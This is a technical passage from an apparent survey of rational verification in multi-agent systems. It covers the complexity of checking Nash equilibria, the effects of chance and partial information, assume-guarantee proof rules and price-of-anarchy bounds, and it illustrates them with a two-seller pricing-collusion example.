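An algorithm that meets this bound relies on punishment, like the folk theorem. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, characterise equilibria by the runs on which the other agents could punish every loser for deviating. To decide whether some equilibrium satisfies φ, the algorithm does the following:

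1. Pick a set of agents that will miss their goals, the losers. The algorithm tries every such set.
2. For each loser, treat all the other agents as one opponent, and compute the states from which that opponent can prevent the loser from ever achieving its goal.
3. Delete every joint action that a loser could exploit, that is, every one where changing only its own action could take it to a state outside that set.
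4. Search what is left of the model for a run that satisfies φ and the goals of all the other agents.

If the search finds a run, all agents can agree to follow it and punish anyone who deviates. If it finds no run for any set of losers, no equilibrium satisfies φ.

With LTL goals, the states in step 2 must also record progress toward each goal. This requires an automaton whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal, which accounts for the long running time. The tool EVE implements a version of this method. As Gutierrez and colleagues point out, the problem stays 2EXPTIME-complete even when the input lists every state of the model explicitly. Reducing the running time therefore means restricting the goals.

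One restriction they study is GR(1), short for general reactivity of rank 1. Its formulas have the form

(G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ),

or "if every a keeps recurring, then so does every b". An example is a server that must keep answering as long as requests keep coming. Whether such a goal holds depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the algorithm can forget the past and needs no large automaton.

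The table lists the complexity of E-Nash for several kinds of goal. The models and strategies are all deterministic, and every agent sees everything that happens except in the last two rows. The answer to A-Nash is yes exactly when the answer to E-Nash with the negated requirement is no.

| Agents' goals | Requirement on the equilibrium | Cost of E-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas | LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
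| Safety: a condition holds in every round | LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) formulas | LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) formulas | GR(1) formula | Polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Long-run average payoff (mean payoff) | LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| Long-run average payoff (mean payoff) | GR(1) formula | NP-complete |
| Parity conditions | Bounds on payoffs | NP-complete |
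| Discounted payoff | Bounds on payoffs | At least as hard as an open problem |
| Energy: a balance never falls below zero | Bounds on payoffs | Undecidable |
| LTL formulas, partial information, two agents | LTL formula | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL formulas, partial information, three or more agents | LTL formula | Undecidable |

In a parity condition, every state has a number, and an agent wins if the smallest number it sees infinitely often is even. Brice proves that the parity and mean-payoff problems with bounds on payoffs are NP-complete for subgame-perfect equilibria too. For games without such equilibria, his repaired check allows responses that are as rational as possible. This check is slightly harder in mean-payoff games, where it is complete for the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems.

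One of the lower-complexity rows can be applied to the collusion formula φ = G ¬(high₁ ∧ high₂). Its negation, F(high₁ ∧ high₂), does not have the GR(1) form, because it concerns a single round. But the modeller can add a bit to the state and have it switch on permanently once both sellers charge High in the same round. "The bit is on infinitely often" is then a GR(1) formula with the same meaning as the negation. If sellers care about their long-run average payoff, the NP-complete row applies, so a collusive equilibrium has a short certificate.

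But average payoffs describe infinitely patient sellers, so they remove δ from the problem. For discounted payoffs, Brice shows that deciding whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs within given bounds is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem. That problem is to decide whether choosing between two numbers a and b in every round can give a discounted total of exactly t. Nobody knew an algorithm for it when his thesis appeared. A short argument can still give the answer for particular games, as it did for the pricing game.

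When no equilibrium of a discounted game lies within the bounds, a systematic search eventually confirms it, which helps anyone trying to prove that collusion is absent. Far-off rounds hardly affect payoffs, so examining a long enough finite part of the game rules out every candidate. The search may run forever only when an equilibrium within the bounds exists. For energy games, by contrast, Brice proves that a search can eventually confirm that a Nash equilibrium within the bounds exists, but no procedure can confirm every case in which none does. A model of firms that must never run out of cash could easily be an energy game.

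### Agents that see different things

The last two rows of the table cover agents that see only part of what happens, such as sellers whose rivals give secret discounts. Going from two agents to three matters because two of them may then have to cooperate against the third without seeing the same things.

If agents 1 and 2 have the goal ψ and agent 3 has the goal ¬ψ, then by the argument used for synthesis, some equilibrium satisfies ψ exactly when agents 1 and 2 have strategies that together guarantee it. When these two agents see different things and cannot share them, they are like two components of a distributed system facing a hostile environment. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether such components can succeed. With only two agents, a deviator faces a single punisher, who has nobody to coordinate with, and the problem is no harder than with full information.

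This complicates competition policy because, in a market with three or more sellers, the remedy of hiding rivals' prices from each other turns verification from a problem that takes a lot of computation into one that no general algorithm can solve.

### Chance and expected payoffs

Chance can have the same effect even when every player has perfect information. In the games that Ummels and Wojtczak study, players take turns moving a token along the edges of a finite graph, and at some vertices chance moves it with fixed probabilities. Each player wins or loses depending on the token's path, and tries to maximise its probability of winning.

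These games always have a Nash equilibrium, but finding one reveals little about the others. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that an earlier algorithm may return an equilibrium in which every player loses with probability 1, even when there is another in which every player wins with probability 1. A verifier needs to know whether there is an equilibrium whose payoffs lie within given bounds. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that this question, called the constrained existence problem, is undecidable. It remains undecidable if the only requirement is that player 0 wins with probability 1, if players may not randomise, and if their strategies may use only finite memory.

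Their proof encodes a two-counter machine, which is a program with a finite list of instructions and two counters that each hold a non-negative whole number. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero and choose the next instruction based on the result. These machines can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it runs forever.

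In the game, player 1 chooses the machine's instructions and player 0 keeps track of the counters. A finite graph cannot store unbounded numbers, so player 0's strategy encodes the counter values as probabilities. If a counter value of c is encoded as the probability 2^(−c), for example, adding 1 to the counter halves the probability. The other eight of the ten players act as inspectors, with two for each counter at even-numbered steps and two for each counter at odd-numbered steps.

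A simplified version of the test shows how a pair of inspectors works. Let x be the stored probability before the machine adds 1, and y the stored probability afterwards, so the update is correct when y = x/2. Chance selects the old or the new record with equal probability, and the payoffs are such that

- inspector A wins with probability 1/2 + (y − x/2)/2;
- inspector B wins with probability 1/2 − (y − x/2)/2.

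Either inspector can instead leave the game for a lottery that it wins with probability 1/2, in which case player 0 loses. A does better by leaving if y is too small, and B does if y is too large, so both are willing to stay only if y is exactly x/2. An equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 therefore has to track the counters without error, and such an equilibrium exists if and only if the machine runs forever.

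Henzinger and Thejaswini observe in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) that the game in this proof always ends. The problem is therefore undecidable even for stopping games, which reach a final state with probability 1 whatever the players do. They add that an easy change to the proof covers subgame-perfect equilibria.

Ummels and Wojtczak proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011) that, even in games with no chance moves, the constrained existence problem is undecidable for randomised strategies when payoffs are long-run averages. For deterministic strategies in the same games, it is NP-complete. If players move simultaneously, such games may have no equilibrium, and whether one exists is also undecidable.

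### Why some games with chance are decidable

These results seem to conflict with *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that rational verification of concurrent stochastic games, where agents act simultaneously and chance helps determine the next state, is 2EXPTIME-complete for both Nash equilibria and the core. That makes it no harder than checking an LTL formula on a Markov decision process.

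The two results make different assumptions about agents' preferences. In the 2021 paper, an agent cares only whether its goal holds with probability 1 or, in another version, with probability above zero, so it is indifferent between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The inspectors in the undecidability proof must react to arbitrarily small changes in their chance of winning, but the agents in the 2021 paper would ignore such changes. If agents maximise the probability of achieving their goals, the problem is undecidable again, even when the question is only whether φ holds with probability 1 in some equilibrium.

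A related exception applies to agents that do maximise probability. Ummels and Wojtczak show that it is decidable whether a game has an equilibrium in which each player wins with probability 0 or 1. For many kinds of goal, this takes polynomial time. The inspectors' 50:50 balance cannot arise in such an equilibrium.

Neither exception fits a market very well. A seller usually prefers a 60 per cent chance of a profitable year to a 50 per cent chance. The all-or-nothing assumption suits components that must work with certainty, such as a communication protocol that must eventually deliver every message.

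### Limiting memory

The constrained existence problem becomes decidable if strategies must be memoryless, meaning that they choose an action, possibly at random, from the current state alone. The problem is then ∃R-complete, a 2020 result that is the starting point for *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025). The equilibrium conditions become polynomial inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities in each strategy. If the strategies must also be deterministic, the problem is typically NP-complete.

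Asadi and colleagues give a five-player example in which an exact equilibrium needs probabilities so small that writing them as ordinary decimals would take exponentially many digits. Their algorithm avoids this by storing numbers in floating-point form and accepting an approximate equilibrium. It runs in nondeterministic polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, and they prove that the approximate problem is still NP-hard.

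A memoryless check can miss collusion, depending on how the modeller defines a state. If a model of the pricing game has only one state, a memoryless seller can't react to its rival's prices, so Low is always the best choice and the check finds no collusive equilibrium, even at δ = 0.9. If the states record the last pair of prices, "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" becomes memoryless, because a seller can follow it by charging High in the first round and afterwards only if both sellers charged High in the previous round. The check then finds collusion whenever δ is at least 0.4. Modellers can always add memory to the state, but the model grows quickly, and no finite amount of memory is enough for every game. Ummels and Wojtczak give a game in which every equilibrium where the first player is sure to win requires infinite memory.

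### Settling for approximate equilibria

Henzinger and Thejaswini keep strategies unrestricted and relax the equilibrium condition instead. Published in July 2026, theirs is the first algorithm to do this for stopping games. The user supplies a game, bounds on each player's expected payoff and a tolerance ε. The algorithm must answer

- "yes" if an exact equilibrium has payoffs within the bounds;
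- "no" if not even an ε-equilibrium comes within ε of the bounds.

Either answer is acceptable for inputs that fall in the gap between these cases. Computer scientists call this a promise problem, because the algorithm has to be right only on inputs promised to lie outside the gap.

The algorithm works because long plays are unlikely. If a stopping game has N non-final states and the smallest transition probability is p, the chance that it is still running after kN moves is at most (1 − p^N)^k. The players can therefore follow an equilibrium for a long but finite time and then switch to memoryless strategies, with little effect on anyone's payoff or incentive to deviate. For each profile, the algorithm needs only each player's expected payoff and the most that player could get by deviating. It divides the space of possible values into small cubes and works backwards from memoryless play,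 one round at a time, to find which cubes the players can reach.

The running time is exponential in the size of the game but only polynomial in the number of digits of ε, so using a much smaller tolerance adds relatively little time. Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, even when players take turns. Its exact complexity therefore lies between PSPACE and EXPTIME.

The pricing game fits this framework if the market closes after each round with probability 1 − δ and each seller then receives only its payoff for that last round. Expected payoffs equal the discounted totals multiplied by 1 − δ, which puts them on the scale of a single round. When δ = 0.3, no equilibrium gives both sellers at least 4, because in equilibrium both always charge Low and earn 3.

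With ε = 0.5, the algorithm may nevertheless answer "yes". If both sellers play "High until someone goes Low, then Low forever", each expects 6, while a seller who undercuts immediately expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. The gain from undercutting is 0.5, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium and the input falls in the gap. With ε = 0.001, the algorithm must answer "no". The counting argument that ruled out High prices when δ is below 0.4, with an error term added, shows that no 0.001-equilibrium gives both sellers at least 3.999.

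A "no" proves that no exact equilibrium has payoffs within the bounds, while a "yes" proves only that some ε-equilibrium has payoffs within ε of them. Both guarantees hold even inside the gap. If collusion is defined by payoffs, a "no" is therefore enough to prove that no exact equilibrium is collusive. But a "no" at ε = 0.001 doesn't rule out collusion between sellers who fail to notice, or don't bother to pursue, a gain of 0.5.

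A verifier can also run the algorithm repeatedly with smaller and smaller ε. If no exact equilibrium lies within the bounds, some run must eventually answer "no". Otherwise there would be better and better approximate equilibria that come closer and closer to meeting the bounds, and in a stopping game these would have an exact equilibrium within the bounds as a limit. If an exact equilibrium within the bounds does exist, every run answers "yes", but no finite number of runs can rule out a later "no". The exact problem can therefore remain undecidable even though each approximate version has an algorithm.

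### Agents with extreme attitudes to risk

A third approach changes what the agents maximise. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, consider extreme pessimists, who judge a strategy by the lowest payoff it yields with positive probability, and extreme optimists, who judge it by the highest. Given a choice between 1 dollar for certain and a 1-in-40 chance of 40 dollars, the pessimist takes the dollar and the optimist takes the gamble. Both would choose the same way if the probability of winning were any other value strictly between 0 and 1.

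For such agents, the constrained existence problem is NP-complete, with no limit on the number of players or their memory. If all the agents are optimists, it can be solved in polynomial time. Henzinger and Thejaswini extend the NP-completeness result to stopping games with simultaneous moves. Brice and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable under a milder change, the entropic risk measure, which is standard in finance and adjusts players' aversion to risk by degrees.

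Because these agents ignore the size of probabilities, δ again has no effect on the pricing game. When the market may close after any round, two pessimists who play "High until someone goes Low, then Low for ever" each count on 6. A pessimist who undercut would risk ending with 3 or less, however small the chance that the market survives another round. These strategies are therefore stable even at δ = 0.01, where sellers with ordinary preferences would never charge High. Brice and colleagues suggest more suitable uses, with pessimists modelling safety-critical systems that must never fail and optimists modelling hackers who can try again as often as necessary.

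### Lower bounds that need no unproved assumption

Some of these results rule out fast algorithms unconditionally, and others depend on a conjecture. The undecidability results and the 2EXPTIME lower bounds need no assumption. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems solvable in doubly exponential time cannot be solved in singly exponential time, and a 2EXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. The same theorem implies that the Nash check of Rajasekaran and Vardi, which is EXPTIME-complete, has no polynomial-time algorithm. However, their finding that subgame-perfect equilibria are easier to check depends on the conjecture that PSPACE and EXPTIME differ.

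Problems that are complete for NP, ∃R or PSPACE might still have polynomial-time algorithms, since nobody has proved that P differs from any of these classes. Many researchers have also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT requires exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Refuting it removes the usual argument that NP-complete problems, such as finding deterministic memoryless equilibria, need close to exponential time in the worst case. The 2EXPTIME and undecidability results still stand because they don't depend on the hypothesis.

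All these bounds concern the hardest inputs of a given size. They rule out a fast method that works for every market, but a particular market may be easy, as the two sellers' game is.

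## Proof rules that check agents separately and combine the results

Each added component multiplies the number of states in a model, so verifiers try to avoid modelling the whole system. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove each component correct under a stated assumption about the others, and then prove that the others satisfy that assumption. This works for claims about all possible behaviours but generally fails for claims about equilibria, because an agent's gain from deviating depends on how the others would react. Separate checks can still establish some weaker guarantees about equilibria.

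### The basic rule

Write M₁ ∥ M₂ for two components running together, and ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ for the claim that M₁ guarantees G in any system where A holds. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩
- M₂ ⊨ A
- therefore M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ G.

For example, let M₁ be a seller playing tit for tat, which copies the rival's last price. Let M₂ be a seller that may open with either price but charges Low from the second round on. Let A be "seller 2 charges Low from the second round on" and G be "seller 1 charges Low from the third round on". The verifier can check each premise against one seller's policy without a model of the other's.

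The rule is sound because M₂'s own model allows for every input that M₂ might receive, so it already contains whatever M₂ does in any run of the combined system. A therefore holds in that run and, by the first premise, so does G. The argument relies on the fact that combining M₂ with another component can rule out some of the behaviours in its model but cannot add new ones, so any property that holds for all of M₂'s behaviours still holds in the combined system.

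How much work the rule saves depends on A. A short assumption lets the verifier replace a large component with a small one, but if A describes M₂ in full, the verifier is again checking the combined model.

When two components depend on each other, the premises ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ do not imply that A and B both hold, because each proof assumes what the other is meant to establish. Suppose both sellers play tit for tat, A is F low₂ ("seller 2 eventually charges Low") and B is F low₁. Each seller charges Low one round after its rival does, so both premises are true. But the two sellers charge High for ever, so A and B are both false.

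A circular argument, in which each component's guarantee depends on the other's, is valid if each depends only on earlier rounds. Suppose each component satisfies its guarantee in the first round, and satisfies it in any later round if the other has satisfied its own in all earlier rounds. Then neither can be the first to violate its guarantee, so neither ever does. This argument works only for guarantees that would be violated in a particular round, such as "always charge High". It doesn't work for "eventually charge Low", because a seller who never charges Low doesn't violate that guarantee in any particular round.

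The valid argument proves that the two sellers collude. Each copy of tit for tat starts by charging High and continues as long as its rival has charged High, so both charge High forever. A verifier can prove this by examining one policy at a time, if it uses the right assumption.

### Adding probabilities

*Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to systems with both random events and open choices. A scheduler is a rule that settles the open choices. In this version, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that every scheduler of M that makes A hold with at least a stated probability also makes G hold with at least a stated probability.

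In one example, a sensor detects a failure and sends a device first a warning and then a shutdown signal. The sensor skips the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, but only 90 per cent of the time without one. The verifier first checks, on the sensor alone, the assumption that a warning precedes the shutdown signal with probability at least 0.8. It then checks, on the device alone, that no scheduler satisfying this assumption causes a faulty shutdown with probability above 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The device therefore shuts down correctly with probability at least 0.98 when combined with the sensor.

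The soundness proof again works from one component's side, using the fact that any scheduler of the whole system, restricted to what M₂ does, is a scheduler of M₂. However, a scheduler of the whole system can stop giving a component turns. This cannot violate a claim that nothing bad happens, but it can violate a claim that something good eventually happens, so for the second kind of claim the rule considers only fair schedulers, which let every component act infinitely often.

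The circular rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues has three premises: M₂ guarantees A₂ without any assumption, M₁ guarantees A₁ given A₂, and M₂ guarantees G given A₁. They added their rules to the model checker PRISM and verified several systems that were too large for it to analyse whole.

The probabilities are often uncertain. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the rules to models whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. In its example, a sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. If that bound holds, a channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if that bound holds too, a receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7. If each step holds for every parameter value in some range, the message arrives with probability at least 0.7 throughout that range.

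A year later Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, let the probabilities vary within a set from step to step. The rules remain sound if the set contains every average of its members and the probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. They do not carry over straightforwardly if each state's probabilities are unknown but fixed. A combined state includes the states of both components, so even if the probabilities are fixed for each combined state, one component's probabilities can change when the other changes state. The first component's own model rules out that behaviour, so the soundness argument breaks down.

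### Agents that choose strategies

The same reasoning covers agents that choose strategies, as long as the claim is about what they can achieve whatever the others do. *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche, 2016) studies stochastic games between a controller and a hostile environment. Its method computes a strategy for each component separately, treating the other components as part of the environment. Once these strategies are fixed, only the environment has choices left, and any sound rule for probabilistic systems applies. For example, if one component's strategy guarantees a property G whenever an assumption A holds, and the other's guarantees A, then the two together guarantee G. The method can miss solutions because each strategy can depend only on the history of its own component.

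*Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) applies assume-guarantee reasoning to the ATL* operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for agents with partial information. If each member of a coalition can achieve its own goal alone, under an assumption about its neighbours that holds, then the coalition can achieve all the goals together. The general problem is undecidable for agents that remember the past. The rule replaces it with decidable questions about single agents, but is sometimes inconclusive.

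In one example, the rule fails to prove a true claim. Two trains share a tunnel, and a controller gives one waiting train at a time a green light. The trains can time their arrivals so that they take turns and each uses the tunnel infinitely often. Neither can ensure this alone, since the controller might always pick the other one, so the rule cannot prove that they can do it together. A second rule lets the verifier treat groups of agents as single units. It can prove every true claim of this kind, but only because a group may be the whole coalition, which leaves the problem undivided.

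Mikulski and colleagues tested both rules on a model of robots carrying packages through a factory, using the software described in *STV+AGR* (2022). With three robots and two locations, the full model had about 550,000 states and the search timed out. The separate checks used 27,000 states and took less than a hundredth of a second. With three robots and three locations, the full model did not fit in memory, but the separate checks still finished. With four robots, the separate checks also timed out. The researchers chose the assumptions by hand, and guessed that one robot had enough energy to deliver a package without help.

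### Why verdicts on single sellers do not add up

Suppose a regulator tests each pricing policy against a competitive rival that always charges Low. Tit for tat passes this test, but two sellers that both use it will charge High in every round when they compete with each other.

The assume-guarantee rule still holds, but the test establishes only one of its premises, ⟨G low₂⟩ M₁ ⟨φ⟩, where φ is "the sellers never both charge High". The rule also requires that the actual rival always charges Low, and another copy of tit for tat does not always do so. Every policy passes this test, because two prices cannot both be High when one of them is always Low. Tit for tat would also pass a stricter test that requires Low prices from the second round on.

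Testing a policy against every possible rival is too strict. Suppose the policy charges High in some round against some rival. If that rival had charged High in the same round, the policy could not have reacted in time, and both prices would have been High. A policy therefore satisfies φ against all rivals only if it never charges High. Certifying each seller this way guarantees φ for the market, but it amounts to a price cap, and it would also ban sellers whose costs make High the competitive price.

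Equilibrium claims consider only rivals that have a reason to behave as they do, and checks on single sellers settle only some of these claims. Checking each seller against a rival that always charges Low is enough to show that always charging Low is an equilibrium, which settles the E-Nash claim for φ. It does not rule out other equilibria. To prove A-Nash, the verifier needs seller 1's best responses to every strategy that seller 2 might use in equilibrium, and the set of those strategies depends on seller 1.

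### New options and new agents

In ordinary verification, adding an option to a model only adds runs, so a claim that some run satisfies a formula stays true. Likewise, a claim that all runs satisfy a formula stays true when the model loses options. Equilibrium claims are not monotonic in this sense, because a new option can destroy old equilibria as well as create new ones.

The best-known case is Braess's paradox, which concerns traffic. The numbers here come from Roughgarden's prize lecture, *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2016). Two drivers have the same start and destination. On the upper route, the first road takes 2x minutes when x drivers use it, and the second takes 12. On the lower route, the first road takes 5 minutes and the second takes 5x. If the drivers do not randomise, every equilibrium puts one driver on each route, with travel times of 14 and 10 minutes,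 or 24 in total.

Now suppose a shortcut opens from the middle of the upper route to the middle of the lower one and takes no time. Whatever the other driver does, the quickest way is now the first upper road, the shortcut and the second lower road, so both drivers take it. Each needs 2 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 14 minutes, for a total of 28. The claim "total travel time is at most 24 minutes", which was true in every equilibrium without randomisation before the shortcut opened, is false in the only equilibrium of the new network.

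A new option can change a game's equilibria even if nobody uses it. Suppose the pricing game lasts two rounds. Both sellers charge Low in the second round and therefore also in the first, at any δ. Now suppose either seller can start a price war, which leaves both with 0 for that round. If one seller starts a war, the other gets 0 whatever it does, so both starting a war is an equilibrium of the last round, as is both charging Low. The sellers can then plan to charge High in the first round, followed by Low if both charged High and war otherwise. Undercutting in the first round gains 2 immediately and loses 3δ in the second, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. No war occurs if the sellers follow the plan.

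An extra agent can have the opposite effect. Suppose a third seller enters the infinitely repeated market and always charges Low. A High price by one of the original sellers then raises the other's earnings by only 1 instead of 5, and still costs the seller that charges it 2. Each High price therefore lowers their joint earnings. In any run with High prices, at least one of them earns less than the 3 a round it could secure by always charging Low, so no equilibrium is collusive at any δ.

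### Building policies that fit together

Some methods construct components that fit together instead of checking existing ones. In Chatterjee and Henzinger's *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007), two processes P₁ and P₂ have goals Φ₁ and Φ₂, and their programs leave some choices open. The algorithm looks for completed versions P₁′ and P₂′ such that

- P₁′ satisfies Φ₂ → Φ₁ with every possible behaviour of P₂;
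- P₂′ satisfies Φ₁ → Φ₂ with every possible behaviour of P₁;
- P₁′ and P₂′ together satisfy both goals.

A partner can then spoil a process's goal only by failing its own.

The test case is mutual exclusion. Two processes share a resource that they must never use at the same time, and each process that requests it must eventually get it. An algorithm that assumes full cooperation may return a solution in which P₁ gets its turn only as long as P₂ keeps making requests. If the processes are assumed to be fully hostile, no solution exists, because P₂ can always start using the resource while P₁ is using it. The conditional version produces Peterson's protocol, a textbook solution. Each process raises a flag, gives the turn to the other, and waits while the other's flag is up and it is the other's turn.

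The solutions are secure equilibria, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdzinski introduced in *Games with Secure Equilibria* (2004). In a secure equilibrium, each player tries first to raise its own payoff and then to lower the other's. For some common kinds of goal, Chatterjee and Henzinger also give proof rules that combine results from separate, simplified models of the game. They assume that every player sees everything, that a run either meets a goal or fails it, and that no player will sacrifice its own goal to harm the other.

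The result also depends on whose goals the designer includes. If each seller's goal is again to earn at least 6 in every round, two copies of tit for tat meet all three conditions. If seller 2 undercut, seller 1 would go Low in the next round, and seller 2 would fail its own goal too. The buyers have no goal in this problem, so the method would accept a cartel as a correct design.

### Open games

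An assumption such as "the rival charges Low" describes what the rival does, but an equilibrium check needs to know what the rival would do after each possible move. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional game theory*, build this information into the parts. They acknowledge that there is no obvious reason why the equilibria of a large game should follow from those of its components. Their solution is the open game, a piece of a game that receives an observation, makes a move and gets back a payoff. It has equilibria only relative to a context, which consists of

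- the observation x that the piece receives;
- a function k that gives the payoff for every move it could make.

*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes the function k as counterfactual reasoning about how the environment might react.

In a single round of the pricing game, seller 2's price determines seller 1's context. If seller 2 charges Low, then k(High) = 1 and k(Low) = 3. If seller 2 charges High, then k(High) = 6 and k(Low) = 8. Low is seller 1's best move in both contexts.

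When two pieces move simultaneously, each one's strategy becomes part of the other's context. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the whole if each is an equilibrium in the context the other creates. When one piece moves after another, the first piece's context includes the second one's strategy, which determines the payoff of each possible first move. *Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018) describes both sequential and simultaneous composition. Once no connections remain open, the result is an ordinary game with its usual equilibria.

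In the repeated game, k has to include the rival's reactions in all later rounds. With δ = 0.5, against a rival that always charges Low, charging High for ever is worth 2 in total and charging Low for ever is worth 6. Against tit for tat, charging High for ever is worth 12 and charging Low for ever is worth 11. The regulator who tested policies only against a competitive rival examined only the first of these contexts.

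Open games describe exactly how equilibria combine, but they do not by themselves make A-Nash easier to check. In a single round, two contexts cover everything a rival can do, but in the repeated game each of the rival's infinitely many strategies creates its own context. The original theory also covered only deterministic strategies. Later work has added randomisation, repeated games and, in *Bayesian open games* (2019), players with private information.

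### Bounds that hold in every equilibrium

A verifier can sometimes check a claim about total cost or welfare for all equilibria without computing any of them. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) presents the method. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the road network with the shortcut, it is 28/24, or 7/6.

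Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in the outcome s, and C(s) for the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with μ < 1, if for every two outcomes s and s*,

C₁(s₁*, s₋₁) + … + Cₙ(sₙ*, s₋ₙ) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

Each term on the left is what one player would pay if it alone switched from s to its part in s*. Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the cheapest outcome. No player gains by switching, so C(s) is no larger than the left-hand side. This gives C(s) ≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s), and therefore

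C(s) ≤ λ/(1−μ) × C(s*).

The same proof covers coarse correlated equilibria, a much larger class of outcomes in which the players' actions are random and may be correlated, for example because everyone reacts to the same signal. The only condition is that no player could lower its expected cost by committing in advance to one fixed action. Each sᵢ* is a fixed action, so the derivation still works with expected costs in place of costs. The proof also applies, in the limit, to the average outcome of players who learn over many rounds, if each player's average regret shrinks to zero.

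For roads on which each of x drivers needs ax + b minutes, the verifier can prove smoothness one road at a time. Suppose x drivers use a road in s and y use it in s*. If one of those y drivers switches to its s* route while everyone else stays in s, at most x + 1 drivers use the road. Summed over the y drivers, each switching alone, the time spent on the road is at most y(a(x+1) + b). For whole numbers, y(x+1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x², so this sum is at most 5/3 of the road's total time in s* plus 1/3 of its total time in s. Adding up all the roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the expected total time in any coarse correlated equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum.

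Because the proof adds up separate results for each road, it holds for any network of such roads and any number of drivers. The shortcut raised the equilibrium total from 24 to 28, but could not have raised it above 2.5 × 24 = 60. The gap between 28 and 60 shows how loose such a bound can be.

Smoothness bounds can be loose partly because their derivation uses only the sum of the players' equilibrium conditions, so they must also hold for some outcomes in which individual players would gain by switching. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, characterise the distributions of outcomes to which smoothness bounds always apply, and show that they include more than the coarse correlated equilibria. If a game has one bad coarse correlated equilibrium, no smoothness bound can show that its Nash equilibria are better.

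### Combining auctions

*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2012) extends the idea to mechanisms, which are rules, such as those of an auction, that turn bids into allocations and payments. Bidders often take part in several auctions at once and plan their bids across all of them. The paper proves that if each auction is smooth on its own, the whole collection is smooth too.

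A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, shows how this works. Let v be the highest value any bidder places on the item, and R the revenue in equilibrium. Suppose the bidder with value v switched to a bid of v/2. It would either win and gain v/2, or lose and gain 0 because somebody else had bid at least v/2, in which case R is at least v/2. Either way it would gain at least v/2 − R. The other bidders could each secure at least 0 by bidding nothing. In equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the bidders together gain at least v/2 − R. Welfare is their gains plus the revenue, so it is at least v/2, half of the maximum possible.

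When several auctions run at once and a bidder's total value is the sum of their values in each auction, each bidder can consider making these switches in all the auctions together. Adding the inequalities across auctions again shows that total welfare is at least half the optimum. The theorem extends to bidders who regard the items as substitutes, but not to bidders who need several items together.

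For some auctions, the welfare guarantees also require that nobody bids above their own value. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder with a value of 0.1 might bid 2 while a rival with a value of 1 bids 0. Neither can gain by changing their bid, yet welfare is a tenth of what it could be. Syrgkanis and Tardos call such auctions weakly smooth and assume no overbidding when they prove guarantees for them.

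### Collusion that welfare bounds allow

A welfare bound can hold even when bidders collude. Suppose two bidders both value every item at 1 and take turns winning a series of auctions with bids close to zero. Each item goes to a bidder who values it as highly as anyone does, so welfare is at its maximum. Collusion only moves money from the auctioneer to the bidders, which does not change total welfare.

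Even where collusion lowers welfare, smoothness of a single round does not rule it out in the repeated game. If the pricing game also includes buyers who lose 4 for every High price, each High price lowers total welfare by 1, because it raises the sellers' joint earnings by only 3. In a single round, a seller that charges High could always earn 2 more by committing to Low, so every coarse correlated equilibrium has both prices Low and welfare is at its maximum. In the repeated game with δ of at least 0.4, both sellers charging High in every round is an equilibrium, and welfare is 2 below its maximum each round.

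The guarantee for a single round does not apply to this equilibrium because smoothness concerns a player who switches actions while everyone else's stay the same. By that measure, each colluding seller has a regret of 2 a round, which is why an auditor can look for regret in one seller at a time. But the sellers keep charging High because their rivals would change their later prices in response to a switch. A verifier could instead treat whole strategies as the actions and look for a smoothness bound on the repeated game, but that bound would have to be loose enough to include the High-price equilibrium.

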